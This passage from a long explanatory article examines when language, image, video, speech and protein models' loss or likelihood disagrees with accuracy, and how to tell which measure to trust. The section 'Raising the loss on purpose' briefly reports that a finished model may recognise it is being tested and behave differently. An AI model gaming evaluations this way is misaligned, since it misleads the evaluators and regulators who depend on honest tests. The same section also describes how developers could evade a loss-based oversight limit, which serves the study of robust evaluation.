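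Ivanov measured loss more carefully than the companies did for their charts. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers and used only text newer than any of the models' training data. He also computed loss separately on web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix, and the three results were nearly the same. This weakens another of Ord's objections, that OpenAI's curve falls because recent models train on more code. Losses on single datasets agreed less consistently, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the choice of text matters.

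The 52 percent figure is still uncertain. It divides a trend among all 19 models by a trend among only the best ones, and these are different kinds of average. Release date also reflects everything that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps more exposure to benchmark questions. Newer models tend to have lower loss too, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and release date, and with only 19 models the margins of error are wide. Restricting the data to one developer changed the result more than Ivanov's other checks did, though 52 percent stayed within the margin of error every time.

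Because all 19 are reasoning models, the estimate also leaves out the jump that came with reasoning. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's scores rose by 22 points at almost constant loss. That is about 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate. A future technique of similar importance would make loss a worse guide than the estimate suggests. Ivanov is unsure whether his result would hold if developers couldn't lower their loss and put all their effort into post-training.

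### Raising the loss on purpose

A developer who wants to look good ordinarily wants a low loss, and the usual worry is that test text has leaked into the training data. Under a limit, a developer gains instead by making its loss look worse than it could be. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to influence it, applies in both cases.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has an infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but it can be as capable as any other model. A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose a few common symbols make up 2 in every 1,000 tokens, and a model gives each occurrence a probability of one in a million when it would otherwise have given it one half. Its average loss rises by about 0.026 nats. If its true loss were 0.69, inside Pachocki's window, its measured loss would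 be 0.716, and it would appear not to have reached the window.

Deliberately making the model overconfident would also raise its loss without changing which token it ranks as most probable. An evaluator with access to the model could undo this by refitting the temperature. They could also find the suppressed symbols by checking the loss on each token, since nearly all the excess would come from a handful of them.

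Ordinary engineering choices are harder to police. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists several that could raise the loss before post-training without weakening the finished model. Developers usually reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining, and they could change how they do this. They could add other objectives to next-token prediction, or switch to a method such as text diffusion that does not minimise the same loss. They could also let the training and test data drift apart in format. A company could do any of these things in good faith, because it has little reason to spend effort on lowering the loss once it no longer benefits from a low one.

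Kaplan stresses that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, and 机器之心 reports his warning that a developer could also evade the limit by adding ordinary next-token prediction to that later stage. The base model would then meet the limit, but the finished model would have learned as much as it would have without the limit. Measuring loss again after post-training would catch some of this, but post-training often makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, so a high loss at that point would be weak evidence of compliance.

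Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim answers that a pretrained model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but grants that deliberate sabotage on a particular dataset would be simple. The two may be thinking of different tests. A developer can easily raise the loss on one known file of code, but should find it considerably harder to do so on unseen text without leaving traces in the token-by-token losses. No one seems to have tried the harder version publicly under test conditions.

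Kaplan's argument about incentives seems stronger than his list of methods. Customers do not choose a model for its pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing if that figure is worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a weaker product or misreport its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch the misreporting. But a finished model may recognise that it is taking the index's tests and behave differently, and Pachocki expects such awareness to increase. A base model's loss is much less vulnerable to this problem because it is a sum of probabilities on fixed text.

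When comparing losses between companies, differences in tokenizers are easier to correct for than differences in test text. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token and would bring its models closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy, and they are right about the tokenizer, since dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens would correct for it. The adjustment has to be precise, because Pachocki's window is only 0.02 nats wide, and at a loss of 0.70 a 3 percent difference in the number of tokens changes the loss per token by about that much. But if two companies each test on their own private code, no calculation can put their results on one scale, and they could manipulate their results on a text they could both see in advance.

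Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to admitting independent evaluators with access similar to that of their own staff. These evaluators could run the same undisclosed text through both companies' unreleased base models, a comparison that the companies' published charts cannot replace.

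## Images, video, speech, proteins and text diffusion

Every comparison so far has involved a language model that predicts text one token at a time and gives each string an exact probability. Models of images, video, speech and proteins also learn to make real data probable, but some give only an approximate likelihood or none that can be computed. Likelihood disagrees with other measures in all of these fields, and image-model researchers described the problem years before large language models existed.

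### Good likelihood, bad pictures

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Researchers usually report an image model's loss in bits per dimension, the total loss in bits divided by that count. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that this figure is a very poor guide to how good the pictures the model generates look.

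Their argument starts with a model p that gives real images a very high likelihood and a useless model q that produces only random specks. A mixture of the two uses p for 1 percent of its pictures and q for the rest:

mixture(x) = 0.01 × p(x) + 0.99 × q(x)

Suppose a mixture draws an image from a model p 1% of the time and produces specks the other 99%. Its likelihood for any image is at least 0.01 × p(x), so its log-likelihood for the whole image is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, below that of p. For an image made of 3,072 numbers, this gap is at most about 0.002 bits per dimension, while the log-likelihoods of different models on images of this size can differ by thousands of nats.

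The reverse case is a lookup table that stores many real images and outputs one of them with imperceptible noise. Its pictures look perfect, but it assigns almost no probability to images it has not stored, so its likelihood on new images is terrible. Replacing the specks in the mixture with this lookup table gives a model that has an excellent likelihood and produces convincing pictures 99 percent of the time, although p has not changed.

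The mixture with specks would still do well on a forced-choice test. When Theis and colleagues use it to classify an image x, the weight on p's answer is

1 ÷ (1 + 99 × q(x) ÷ p(x))

For a realistic image, p(x) is so much larger than q(x) that the weight is practically 1. If two images both look realistic, the log-likelihood of each falls by the same 4.61 nats, so the margin between them does not change. Likelihood and forced choice therefore agree here, but neither reflects the quality of the samples.

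These mixtures are artificial and prove only that the measures can disagree. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that fooled people more often. They point out that it used small image patches and that all its models had been trained to maximise likelihood, so the correlation might not hold across a wider range of models. They recommend testing a model on its intended task. Compression needs a model that gives some probability to every plausible image, but filling in a damaged part of a photograph may need only one plausible result.

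### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that transforms images reversibly and so gives exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured its loss on new CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Glow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, the opposite of what one would expect from its training data.

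| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The gap in the first pair of rows is about 3,300 bits per image. Someone who used likelihood to decide which of two images belonged with the training data would choose the house number most of the time. The effect did not come from a few outliers, persisted throughout training, and also appeared in two other kinds of image model. But a Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

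Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the gap came from a term in Glow's likelihood that measures how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around an image. The term did favour house numbers, but house numbers still got higher likelihoods in a version of Glow where the term is the same for every image. For such models, they could explain the gap mathematically in terms of the averages and variances of the two collections and the curvature of the model's log-likelihood.

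A simple example shows how variance can do this. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 numbers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its average loss on images from this distribution is 1.419 nats per number. On images whose numbers have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 1.044, because those numbers stay closer to the peak of the curve. The difference is 1,152 nats per image, while the loss on images from the learned distribution has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. Even a perfect model would therefore give nearly every one of these low-contrast images a higher likelihood than any image from the distribution it learned.

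In this example, the out-of-distribution images stand out because their likelihoods are too high. The 2019 follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, checks whether a group of images has about the usual likelihood for the training data, so an unusually high likelihood also counts as a warning. This check cannot help when in-distribution and out-of-distribution likelihoods overlap. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs likelihoods so close to those of new faces that no threshold could separate them. The other two kinds of model showed less overlap.

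### Possible and impossible videos

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them a seemingly impossible event and checking whether it surprises them. IntPhys and its 2025 successor, IntPhys 2, apply this design to video models, using pairs of computer-generated clips that differ in one physical violation, such as an object that vanishes or passes through another. Researchers have mostly used such tests on models that see the start of a clip and predict the following frames, measuring surprise by the prediction error. This doesn't suit a model that generates videos from a written description alone.

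*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to diffusion models, which include most current video generators. In training, a diffusion model receives clips with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. It makes a new clip by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. The exact likelihood of a clip is impractical to compute, so *LikePhys* substitutes the denoising loss, which is the average squared error of the noise prediction.

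1. A simulator renders a valid clip and an impossible one with the same camera, lighting, textures and shapes. In the impossible version, for example, a ball bounces higher than it fell or a shadow disappears.
2. The researchers add identical noise to both clips at ten levels, from slight to severe.
3. They average each clip's denoising loss over the ten levels.
4. The model makes an error if the impossible clip has the same loss as the valid one or a lower loss.

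The benchmark has twelve scenarios, with ten variations of each. Guessing would give an error rate of 50 percent. Seven of the twelve models did better than that on average, but not by much, and the averages hide strong preferences in both directions:

| Error rate | Average of 12 scenarios | Pendulum | Waving cloth | River flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 43.6% | 21.7% | 77.1% | 68.0% |
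| Wan2.1, 14B | 43.8% | 13.3% | 34.3% | 64.0% |
| CogVideoX1.5, 5B | 43.8% | 31.7% | 22.9% | 68.0% |
| CogVideoX, 5B | 49.8% | 65.0% | 81.4% | 40.0% |
| AnimateDiff | 60.8% | 51.7% | 78.6% | 44.0% |

On waving cloth, eight of the twelve models had error rates above 75 percent. Random guessing would give about 50 percent, so something in the impossible clips must have made them easier to denoise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an implausible event can be visually simpler than a real one, much as the house-number images were easier for Glow.

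The error rate had almost no correlation with visual quality across models: −0.05 for aesthetic quality, −0.01 for both subject and background consistency, and 0.15 for motion smoothness. A model can therefore make attractive videos without giving physically possible events a higher likelihood. To test whether the error rate predicts physical realism, Yuan and colleagues generated 120 videos per model and asked people to rate their realism from 1 to 5. Ranking the models by error rate and by human rating gave a Kendall's tau of 0.44, so about 72 percent of pairs of models came in the same order. The best automatic evaluator of the generated videos reached 0.39. The evidence that the error rate tracks realism is encouraging but thin. There were at most a dozen models, so one or two pairs changing order would close the gap between 0.44 and 0.39, and tau between unrelated rankings would have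 a standard deviation of at least 0.22.

The denoising loss used in place of likelihood is, in theory, an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant, and the gap between them can differ from clip to clip. Suppose the valid clip has a true negative log-likelihood of 100 and a bound of 110, while the impossible clip has a true value of 102 and a bound of 104. The test then counts an error, although the model gives the valid clip the higher likelihood. Yuan and colleagues assume that the loss and the likelihood rank clips the same way, without ruling this out. They did check that the preference pointed the same way at most noise levels and that rewording the text prompt made little difference.

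### Half a second of speech

A spoken language model converts a recording into tokens and learns to predict the next one, so it has a perplexity, as a text model does. Researchers test these models on pairs of recordings. sWUGGY pairs spoken words with invented ones, and sBLIMP pairs grammatical spoken sentences with ungrammatical ones, as BLiMP does for text. A newer test, SALMon, checks whether a model is sensitive to changes in sound. Both recordings in a SALMon pair begin the same way, but in one the speaker, the speaker's gender or mood, the background noise or the room changes abruptly partway through. The model should give the consistent recording the lower perplexity.

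Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation*, argue that perplexity over the whole recording is the wrong score for this test. In the better models, loss rises sharply after the change and then soon returns to normal. Averaging over every token buries the rise under differences in wording and tone elsewhere in the recording. They tried three changes to the score:

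- the highest average loss in any short window of the recording
- the average loss in the half second after the change
- the loss after subtracting what the continuation would cost without the opening, a correction close to PMI

The third score raised the accuracy of the strongest model, Llama-Mimi, from 80.9 to 90.4 percent. It lowered the accuracy of several models built on HuBERT, an older kind of speech token, so Llama-Mimi's measured lead over the HuBERT models widened.

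Hsu and colleagues then compared the scores with human ratings of what the models produce. Each model continued 50 recordings, and five people rated every continuation from 1 to 5. Across seven models, the correlation between test score and average rating was 0.62 for ordinary perplexity, 0.72 for the half-second score and 0.73 for the score corrected for the opening. The results were mixed when the models were ranked separately on each of the six kinds of change. Average Kendall's tau rose from 0.44 to 0.48 with the correction, or about two more pairs in the right order out of 126, but fell to 0.40 with the half-second score. The new scores are better for judging how good the best model is than for telling which of two models is better.

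A different method ranked the models much better, with an average tau of 0.67. Hsu and colleagues let each model continue the recording, then used a separate audio model to check whether the result was closer to the consistent ending or the inconsistent one. They explain the HuBERT models' results by saying that these models detect a change from patterns across the whole recording, including the part after the change, whereas a model generating speech has to get the voice right immediately and cannot look ahead. They expect whole-recording perplexity to remain the best choice for meaning, so their criticism does not extend to sWUGGY and sBLIMP.

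### Proteins: better prediction, worse ranking

Proteins are chains built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and a protein language model learns to predict them from databases of natural sequences. To predict which mutations will damage a protein, the usual score is the log-probability of the mutated chain minus that of the natural one, which is a margin between two nearly identical strings. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of mutants and measure how well each one works. The model is judged by the rank correlation between its scores and these measurements.

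Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues (2022), in *ProGen2*, trained models of four sizes on the same mixture of sequences:

| Parameters | Perplexity on new sequences | Rank correlation with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12.9 | 0.456 |
| 764 million | 11.2 | 0.505 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.1 | 0.485 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.9 | 0.476 |

The two figures for 764 million parameters come from two versions of the model with different maximum input lengths. Perplexity improves at every step, while performance at ranking mutations peaks at the second size and then gets worse. The two measures therefore order the models differently, and the disagreement is much more systematic than the reversals among the small language models trained on newspaper text.

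The proposed reason is that the database reflects common ancestry and biologists' choices of which organisms to sequence, as well as which proteins evolution has preserved because they function. Suppose that 90 of 100 known relatives of a protein have the amino acid alanine at one position only because they inherited it from the same recent ancestor. The best predictor of the database gives alanine a probability of 0.90 at that position, even if another amino acid would work just as well. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that a smaller model can capture the main features of working proteins but cannot match the database exactly, which partly protects it from the effects of ancestry and sequencing choices.

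Larger models did better when the mutants were further from any natural protein. In three of four such collections, the largest model had the best score or tied for it. In one of them, which contained mutants of GB1, a protein with few known relatives, it was far better than the others at finding the best variants. A larger model can therefore do better or worse depending on how far the candidates are from natural proteins.

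Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, examined protein by protein why larger models can rank mutations less well. They tested six versions of ESM2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on 154 sets of laboratory measurements. The version with 650 million parameters ranked mutations better than those with 3 and 15 billion. Larger versions gave the natural proteins a higher likelihood, but rankings were best when that likelihood was moderate, at a typical probability of about 0.3 per amino acid. Within that range, all six sizes performed about equally well.

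A protein model can predict the effects of mutations poorly because it is too uncertain or too certain about the natural sequence. A model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability scores every mutation as harmless. A model that gives the natural amino acid a probability of 0.999 leaves 0.001 for the other 19, so every mutation at that position scores −6.9 or lower. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so low scores alone would do no harm. But when a model is nearly certain everywhere, tiny differences in certainty decide which positions look most sensitive. Mutations score about 2.3 nats lower where the natural amino acid has probability 0.9999 than where it has 0.999. For PTEN, a well-studied human protein, the version with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth, while the smallest and largest versions were both below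 0.3.

Hou and colleagues also separated ranking within a position from ranking across positions. For the 19 possible substitutions at a single position, the ranking kept improving as the model's probability for the natural amino acid rose. The decline came only from comparing different positions. This resembles the difference between matched and unmatched sentence pairs, because substitutions at one position share the same surroundings. Even so, no model reached an average correlation above 0.3 on the single-position task, so most of the useful signal lies in comparing positions, where the decline occurs.

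They partly disagree with the explanation in *ProGen2*. They found that an excess of close relatives in the training data did not cause the decline at high likelihood, which counts against the simplest form of the ancestry argument. Chance also plays a role, since five copies of an older model, ESM1v, that differed only in their random starting point gave about a tenth of the proteins losses more than 0.5 nats apart.

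The decline beyond a certain size is common but not universal. arogozhnikov (2026), in *protein lms*, summarises Pascal Notin's finding that the performance of several model families levels off after 1 billion parameters and falls after 5 billion. *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2*, a benchmark for antibody drugs, found that performance mostly stayed flat as size increased, with marginal gains on heat stability. More training data does not reliably help either. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested 14 copies of one model trained on yearly snapshots of a sequence database from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation rose and fell but never exceeded 0.38. It dropped between 2018 and 2021 although the database gained a billion sequences. Fitting a simple regression to laboratory results for 10 percent of the mutants raised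 it to 0.52.

*In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* (2025) reports that protein models give anomalously high likelihoods to sequences that contain the same motif twice, because the model can predict the second copy from the first. This predictability is unrelated to whether the protein works. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) reports that DNA models' accuracy on harmful mutations falls sharply when the original sequence is itself improbable. Vamvas and Sennrich's translation systems had the same trouble choosing between two strings that they would never have generated.

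### Text diffusion and generative perplexity

Diffusion models can also write text. They start from a fully scrambled or masked passage and revise many positions at once, which could make them faster than models that write one token at a time. But nobody can practically compute the probability of a finished passage, since it is a sum over all the sequences of revisions that could have led to it. Researchers therefore report generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the diffusion model's samples under a fixed ordinary language model, typically GPT-2 Large.

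Despite its name, this measure reverses the roles in ordinary perplexity. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, write out the difference. The average loss of a whole passage, in nats, is

ordinary: H(real text) + D(real text, model)

generative: H(samples) + D(samples, scorer)

H is entropy, which measures how varied the passages are, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first line again splits the loss into unavoidable and excess parts, and its H is the same for every model under test. In the second line, H is the entropy of the model under test, so the model's score improves if its samples become either more like the scorer's text or less varied. A model gets the lowest possible score by always generating the scorer's single most probable passage.

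Franca and Tong showed how easily this happens by building four text generators that need no training. Periodic-400 lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until it has 1,024 tokens. Mirror draws random common tokens for the first half of a passage and copies them into the second half. A third generator strings together common five-token phrases. The table compares these with real web text and some trained models. Entropy here measures the variety of tokens within a passage, and MAUVE compares a set of samples with real text on a scale from 0 to 1.

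| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Entropy within a passage | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary next-token model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

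Periodic-400 beats nearly every trained model, although its passage begins with a comma, "the" and a full stop and never forms a sentence. Repetition probably explains most of its score. The passage repeats a list of 400 tokens, so the scorer can predict the other 624 by copying from earlier in the passage. If it predicted those perfectly, each of the first 400 could have a probability of only about one in 2,000 (7.6 nats) and the perplexity would still be 19.6. Repeated motifs in proteins expose the same weakness.

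Researchers usually report entropy within a passage to detect repetitive text. Periodic-400 has the highest entropy in the table because it uses 400 different tokens equally or almost equally often. Entropy within a passage also can't show that all of Periodic-400's samples are identical. Measuring the variety at each position across samples would show this, because the result would be zero.

The problem affects trained models too. When CoBit-M took more steps to write each passage, its generative perplexity fell below that of real text, but its samples grew more alike and, by another measure, steadily further from real text. In 300 pairwise comparisons of 35-word extracts, nine people ranked CoBit-M below the ordinary next-token model, even though that model's generative perplexity is nearly twice as high. The human rankings are rough because each model received only a few dozen judgments.

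Franca and Tong prefer to use language models to judge sample quality. Three of the four they tried ranked every untrained generator below every trained model. However, any method that judges passages one at a time, or in pairs against fixed opponents, also fails to measure variety, so a generator could maximize its wins by always writing its best passage. Franca and Tong therefore recommend reporting judges' preferences together with measures of variety and of distance from real text.

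### Causes that recur and causes that don't

The most widespread cause of disagreement is that models assign higher likelihood to anything easy to predict, whether or not it is relevant to the question. This raises the scores of low-contrast images, repeated protein motifs and recycled lists of tokens, and perhaps of the simpler impossible videos. Text models are similarly biased towards short and common answers. Matching the options removes much of this bias in every medium, but videos are harder to match than sentences because a single impossible event can change thousands of pixels.

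Averaging is also a cause in speech, where the part that distinguishes the options lasts half a second. It can't explain the protein results, because a mutation's score is already the difference between the scores of two chains. Overconfidence fits those results better, at least for the largest ESM2 models. In proteins, as in text, the most probable answer in the data may also be wrong. An amino acid inherited from a common ancestor can mislead a model, just as a popular mistake about the capital of Australia can.

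Other causes are specific to certain kinds of model. The gap between the denoising loss and the true likelihood arises only in models without a computable likelihood. The reward for lack of variety arises when another model scores the samples, which doesn't happen with ordinary loss. Images also have a problem that text doesn't. Files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but models often treat them as continuous, so a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating probability on the exact stored values. Theis and colleagues describe the standard remedy of adding random noise of up to one unit to every value before measuring likelihood.

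## How to decide which measure to trust

Loss and forced-choice accuracy measure different abilities, so a disagreement between them often doesn't need to be resolved. Someone who wants to compress files can ignore accuracy, while someone who needs a model to pick the better of two replies can mostly ignore loss. The choice is harder when neither measure quite matches the intended use, or when either figure may be wrong.

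### Start with the use

| Use | Measure that matches it | Main weakness | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing or predicting data | Bits per byte on unseen data of the same kind | The ranking can change with the kind of text | Loss on a second collection, compared document by document |
| Choosing a base model to train further | Bits per byte on several kinds of text newer than the models | Weak for close pairs, and misleading for instruction-tuned models | The same short fine-tuning run on each candidate |
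| Testing one specific distinction | Likelihood comparison on matched pairs | A common mistake can be more probable than the correct form | Margins on the deciding words, and native speakers' or experts' judgments |
| Ranking or judging options | Accuracy with the options shown as they will appear in use | Models may favour a position, a letter or an answer such as "yes" | The same options in a different order |
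| Writing answers for people | Generated answers, compared with a reference answer | The grading program can misread answers | A hand-checked sample |

The weakness in the third row can push scores far below chance. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs. Ukrainian names change form when used to address someone, so *Oleh* becomes *Olezhe*. By total likelihood, the models preferred the required form in only 15.3 percent of the pairs testing this rule, although they scored 95.1 percent on subject-verb agreement. Dividing by the number of tokens raised the figure to 32.3 percent, still well below chance. On phrases borrowed from Russian, the failures were concentrated in 7 of 46 items, mostly ones where Ukrainians themselves commonly use the non-standard phrase. Comparing likelihoods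 therefore shows which form a model would tend to write, and a model used as a grammar checker needs a different test.

Forced-choice accuracy can hide a model's habit of always choosing the same answer. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed leaderboard results for 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. In one task of 250 yes-or-no questions, the model BgGPT got all 122 "yes" questions right and all 128 "no" questions wrong, and another model did exactly the reverse. Their accuracies were similar, at 48.8 and 51.2 percent, and a program that always gave the same answer would do as well.

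Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model can write its own answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83 percent on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. They then tested a model on mathematics problems whose written answers a program can verify. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the program was 0.26 for multiple choice and 0.97 when a second small model compared the written answer with the reference. Changing the method also changed the rankings of several models.

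A model may answer a question correctly only when given options, or only when answering freely. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, asked five commercial models the same questions in both formats. It sets aside the 39 percent of cases in which the free answer was partly right. In a further 19 percent of cases the model was right only with options, and in 6 percent only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options.

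### Checks when loss and accuracy disagree

Six checks cover the common causes of a reversal between two models, with the cheapest first.

1. Compute both losses in bits per byte on the same unseen text. If the order changes, the tokenizers caused the disagreement. Taylor and McCoy saw the order change in this way for Mixtral and Gemma. Then repeat the measurement on another kind of text. If the order changes there, the disagreement depends on the text, and only text similar to the intended use should count.
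2. Use a paired test to see whether the accuracy gap exceeds noise. If the paired statistic is well below 2, nobody has established a disagreement, and a well-measured loss advantage is the better evidence. If it is above 2, the gap is probably real, unless the questions come in related groups.
3. Refit each model's temperature on separate text and compute the losses again. If the order of the losses now matches the order of the accuracies, the less accurate model was only ahead because its rival was badly calibrated. If the order stays the same, the difference in loss lies in the predictions themselves.
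4. Look at the margins on the deciding words. If the accuracy leader keeps its lead on these words alone, it handles the distinction better, and its higher loss comes from other parts of the text. If the lead disappears, it came from surrounding words. Margins close to zero on most of the disputed items mean that small changes to the model or prompt could reverse the ranking.
5. Rescore the same items with a second method, such as option letters instead of likelihood comparison. If the ranking survives, it probably reflects the models. If it reverses, the scoring method caused the disagreement, and the method closest to the intended use should decide.
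6. Compare the scored choices with generated answers. If a model often writes something other than its scored choice, the score is a poor guide to what users will see, even if the accuracy figures happen to match.

Grouped questions can make the noise check far too optimistic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of r within a group, the standard error grows by roughly

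√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

Minimal pairs built from templates have the same problem. The 300 Ukrainian pairs on forms of address, for instance, use only eight sentence frames.

A disagreement can also come from faulty software. Zhang and colleagues left the Gemma models out of their loss comparison because a widely used evaluation program handles long documents in a way that made those models' figures unreliable. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that three models with 12 billion parameters returned no valid probabilities on the team's hardware, so a program that only recorded scores would have marked all 1,444 answers wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, ran a benchmark's reference solutions through its standard grading program, which accepted only about 70 percent of them until the developers fixed it. Grading the reference solutions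 takes minutes and would catch many such errors.

Tests that use option letters also need to show each pair in both orders. Babarytskyi and colleagues did this without worked examples in the prompt, and ten of their 19 models named the same letter both times on more than 95 percent of pairs. Every base model picked the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 20 percent of pairs. Only four models did so on more than 60 percent, and all four were instruction-tuned.

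They conclude that for most of these models the prompted score mainly measures a preference for one position, but the score averages the margin over both orders, which removes a constant preference. If a model favours the right sentence by 0.3 nats and the letter A by 2.0 nats, its margin is 2.3 when the right sentence is A and −1.7 when it is B, which averages to 0.3. Their clearest example, the base model Gemma 3 12B, scored 84.6 percent although it picked the same sentence in both orders only 19 percent of the time. A model that responded only to position would score about 50 percent, so the 84.6 percent is good evidence that Gemma distinguishes the sentences. A user who asks about each pair only once would still get nearly the same letter every time. The averaged score is therefore better for studying what a model has learned, while a single-order score is better for deciding whether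 to use it as a judge.

### Leaked test data

If test questions enter a model's training data, every measure computed on them can improve without any gain in ability, and the measures improve by different amounts. A leak can therefore cause or hide a disagreement between loss and accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how leaked test questions affect loss and accuracy in their 2026 experiments. They trained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. From the models trained on clean text, they estimated that the lowest loss a model could reach on the test with unlimited computing power was 3.59 nats per token. Almost every model that had seen even one copy got below that limit. Accuracy on written solutions barely changed with up to 10 copies, then jumped to its maximum at about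 100. The limit is extrapolated from five small models, and a large clean model could probably beat it, but it is clear enough that lowering the loss takes far fewer leaked copies than enabling the model to write out the solutions.

| Measure | Effect of a leak | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | Leaked documents become more probable, but a leaked benchmark hardly matters | Much lower loss on old text than on new text of the same kind |
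| Likelihood comparison | The right option becomes more probable; if the leak includes the wrong options too, the margin may change less | Accuracy falls on newly written items |
| Option letters | The model may learn the letter of the answer | Accuracy falls when the options change places |
| Generated answers | The model must reproduce a longer passage, which usually takes more copies | Accuracy falls sharply when the model samples its output more randomly |

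Rewording the questions is a common test for leaks, but the evidence on it conflicts. In the MATH experiments, accuracy fell to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems, however many copies the models had seen. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, found that larger models still benefited from leaked answers after rewording. He wrote 2,048 four-option programming tasks in which the right option depended on a private fact that nobody could work out from the task, then fine-tuned two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on tasks whose answers the model had seen, and the gap was still 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording. These gaps depend on how strongly he applied the fine-tuning, so they can't be used to correct for other leaks.

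The two results are probably compatible. The MATH models were too small to solve the problems and could only recite solutions, while Singh's models had learned which option went with each task. That association is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, so a forced-choice score inflated by leaked questions may stay high after the questions are reworded. Testing on new questions is safer than rewording the old ones.

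Researchers detect leaked test questions in three main ways, and all of them miss some. The oldest is to look for questions with unusually low loss. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differ only in whether the training text contained extra material, including test questions repeated up to 256 times. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used these models to test several detectors. On MMLU, the chance that a leaked question had a lower loss than a clean one was 53 percent for questions inserted once, 72 percent for 16 copies and nearly 100 percent for 64 or more. Loss can therefore reveal that a model has seen a whole test, even when it can't reliably identify the questions the model saw only once.

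Another method is to give the model the first part of a question and check whether it completes the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, found that the result depends heavily on how much text is left. With 60 percent of each MATH problem in the prompt, one version of Qwen2.5 closely reproduced the ending in 31.5 percent of problems with at most eight words left, and in 5.5 percent of those with 25 or more. With 80 percent of each problem in the prompt, seven models together completed, word for word, 6.2 percent of problems from a contest held after their release. Anand recommends giving at most 60 percent of the question and leaving at least 15 words.

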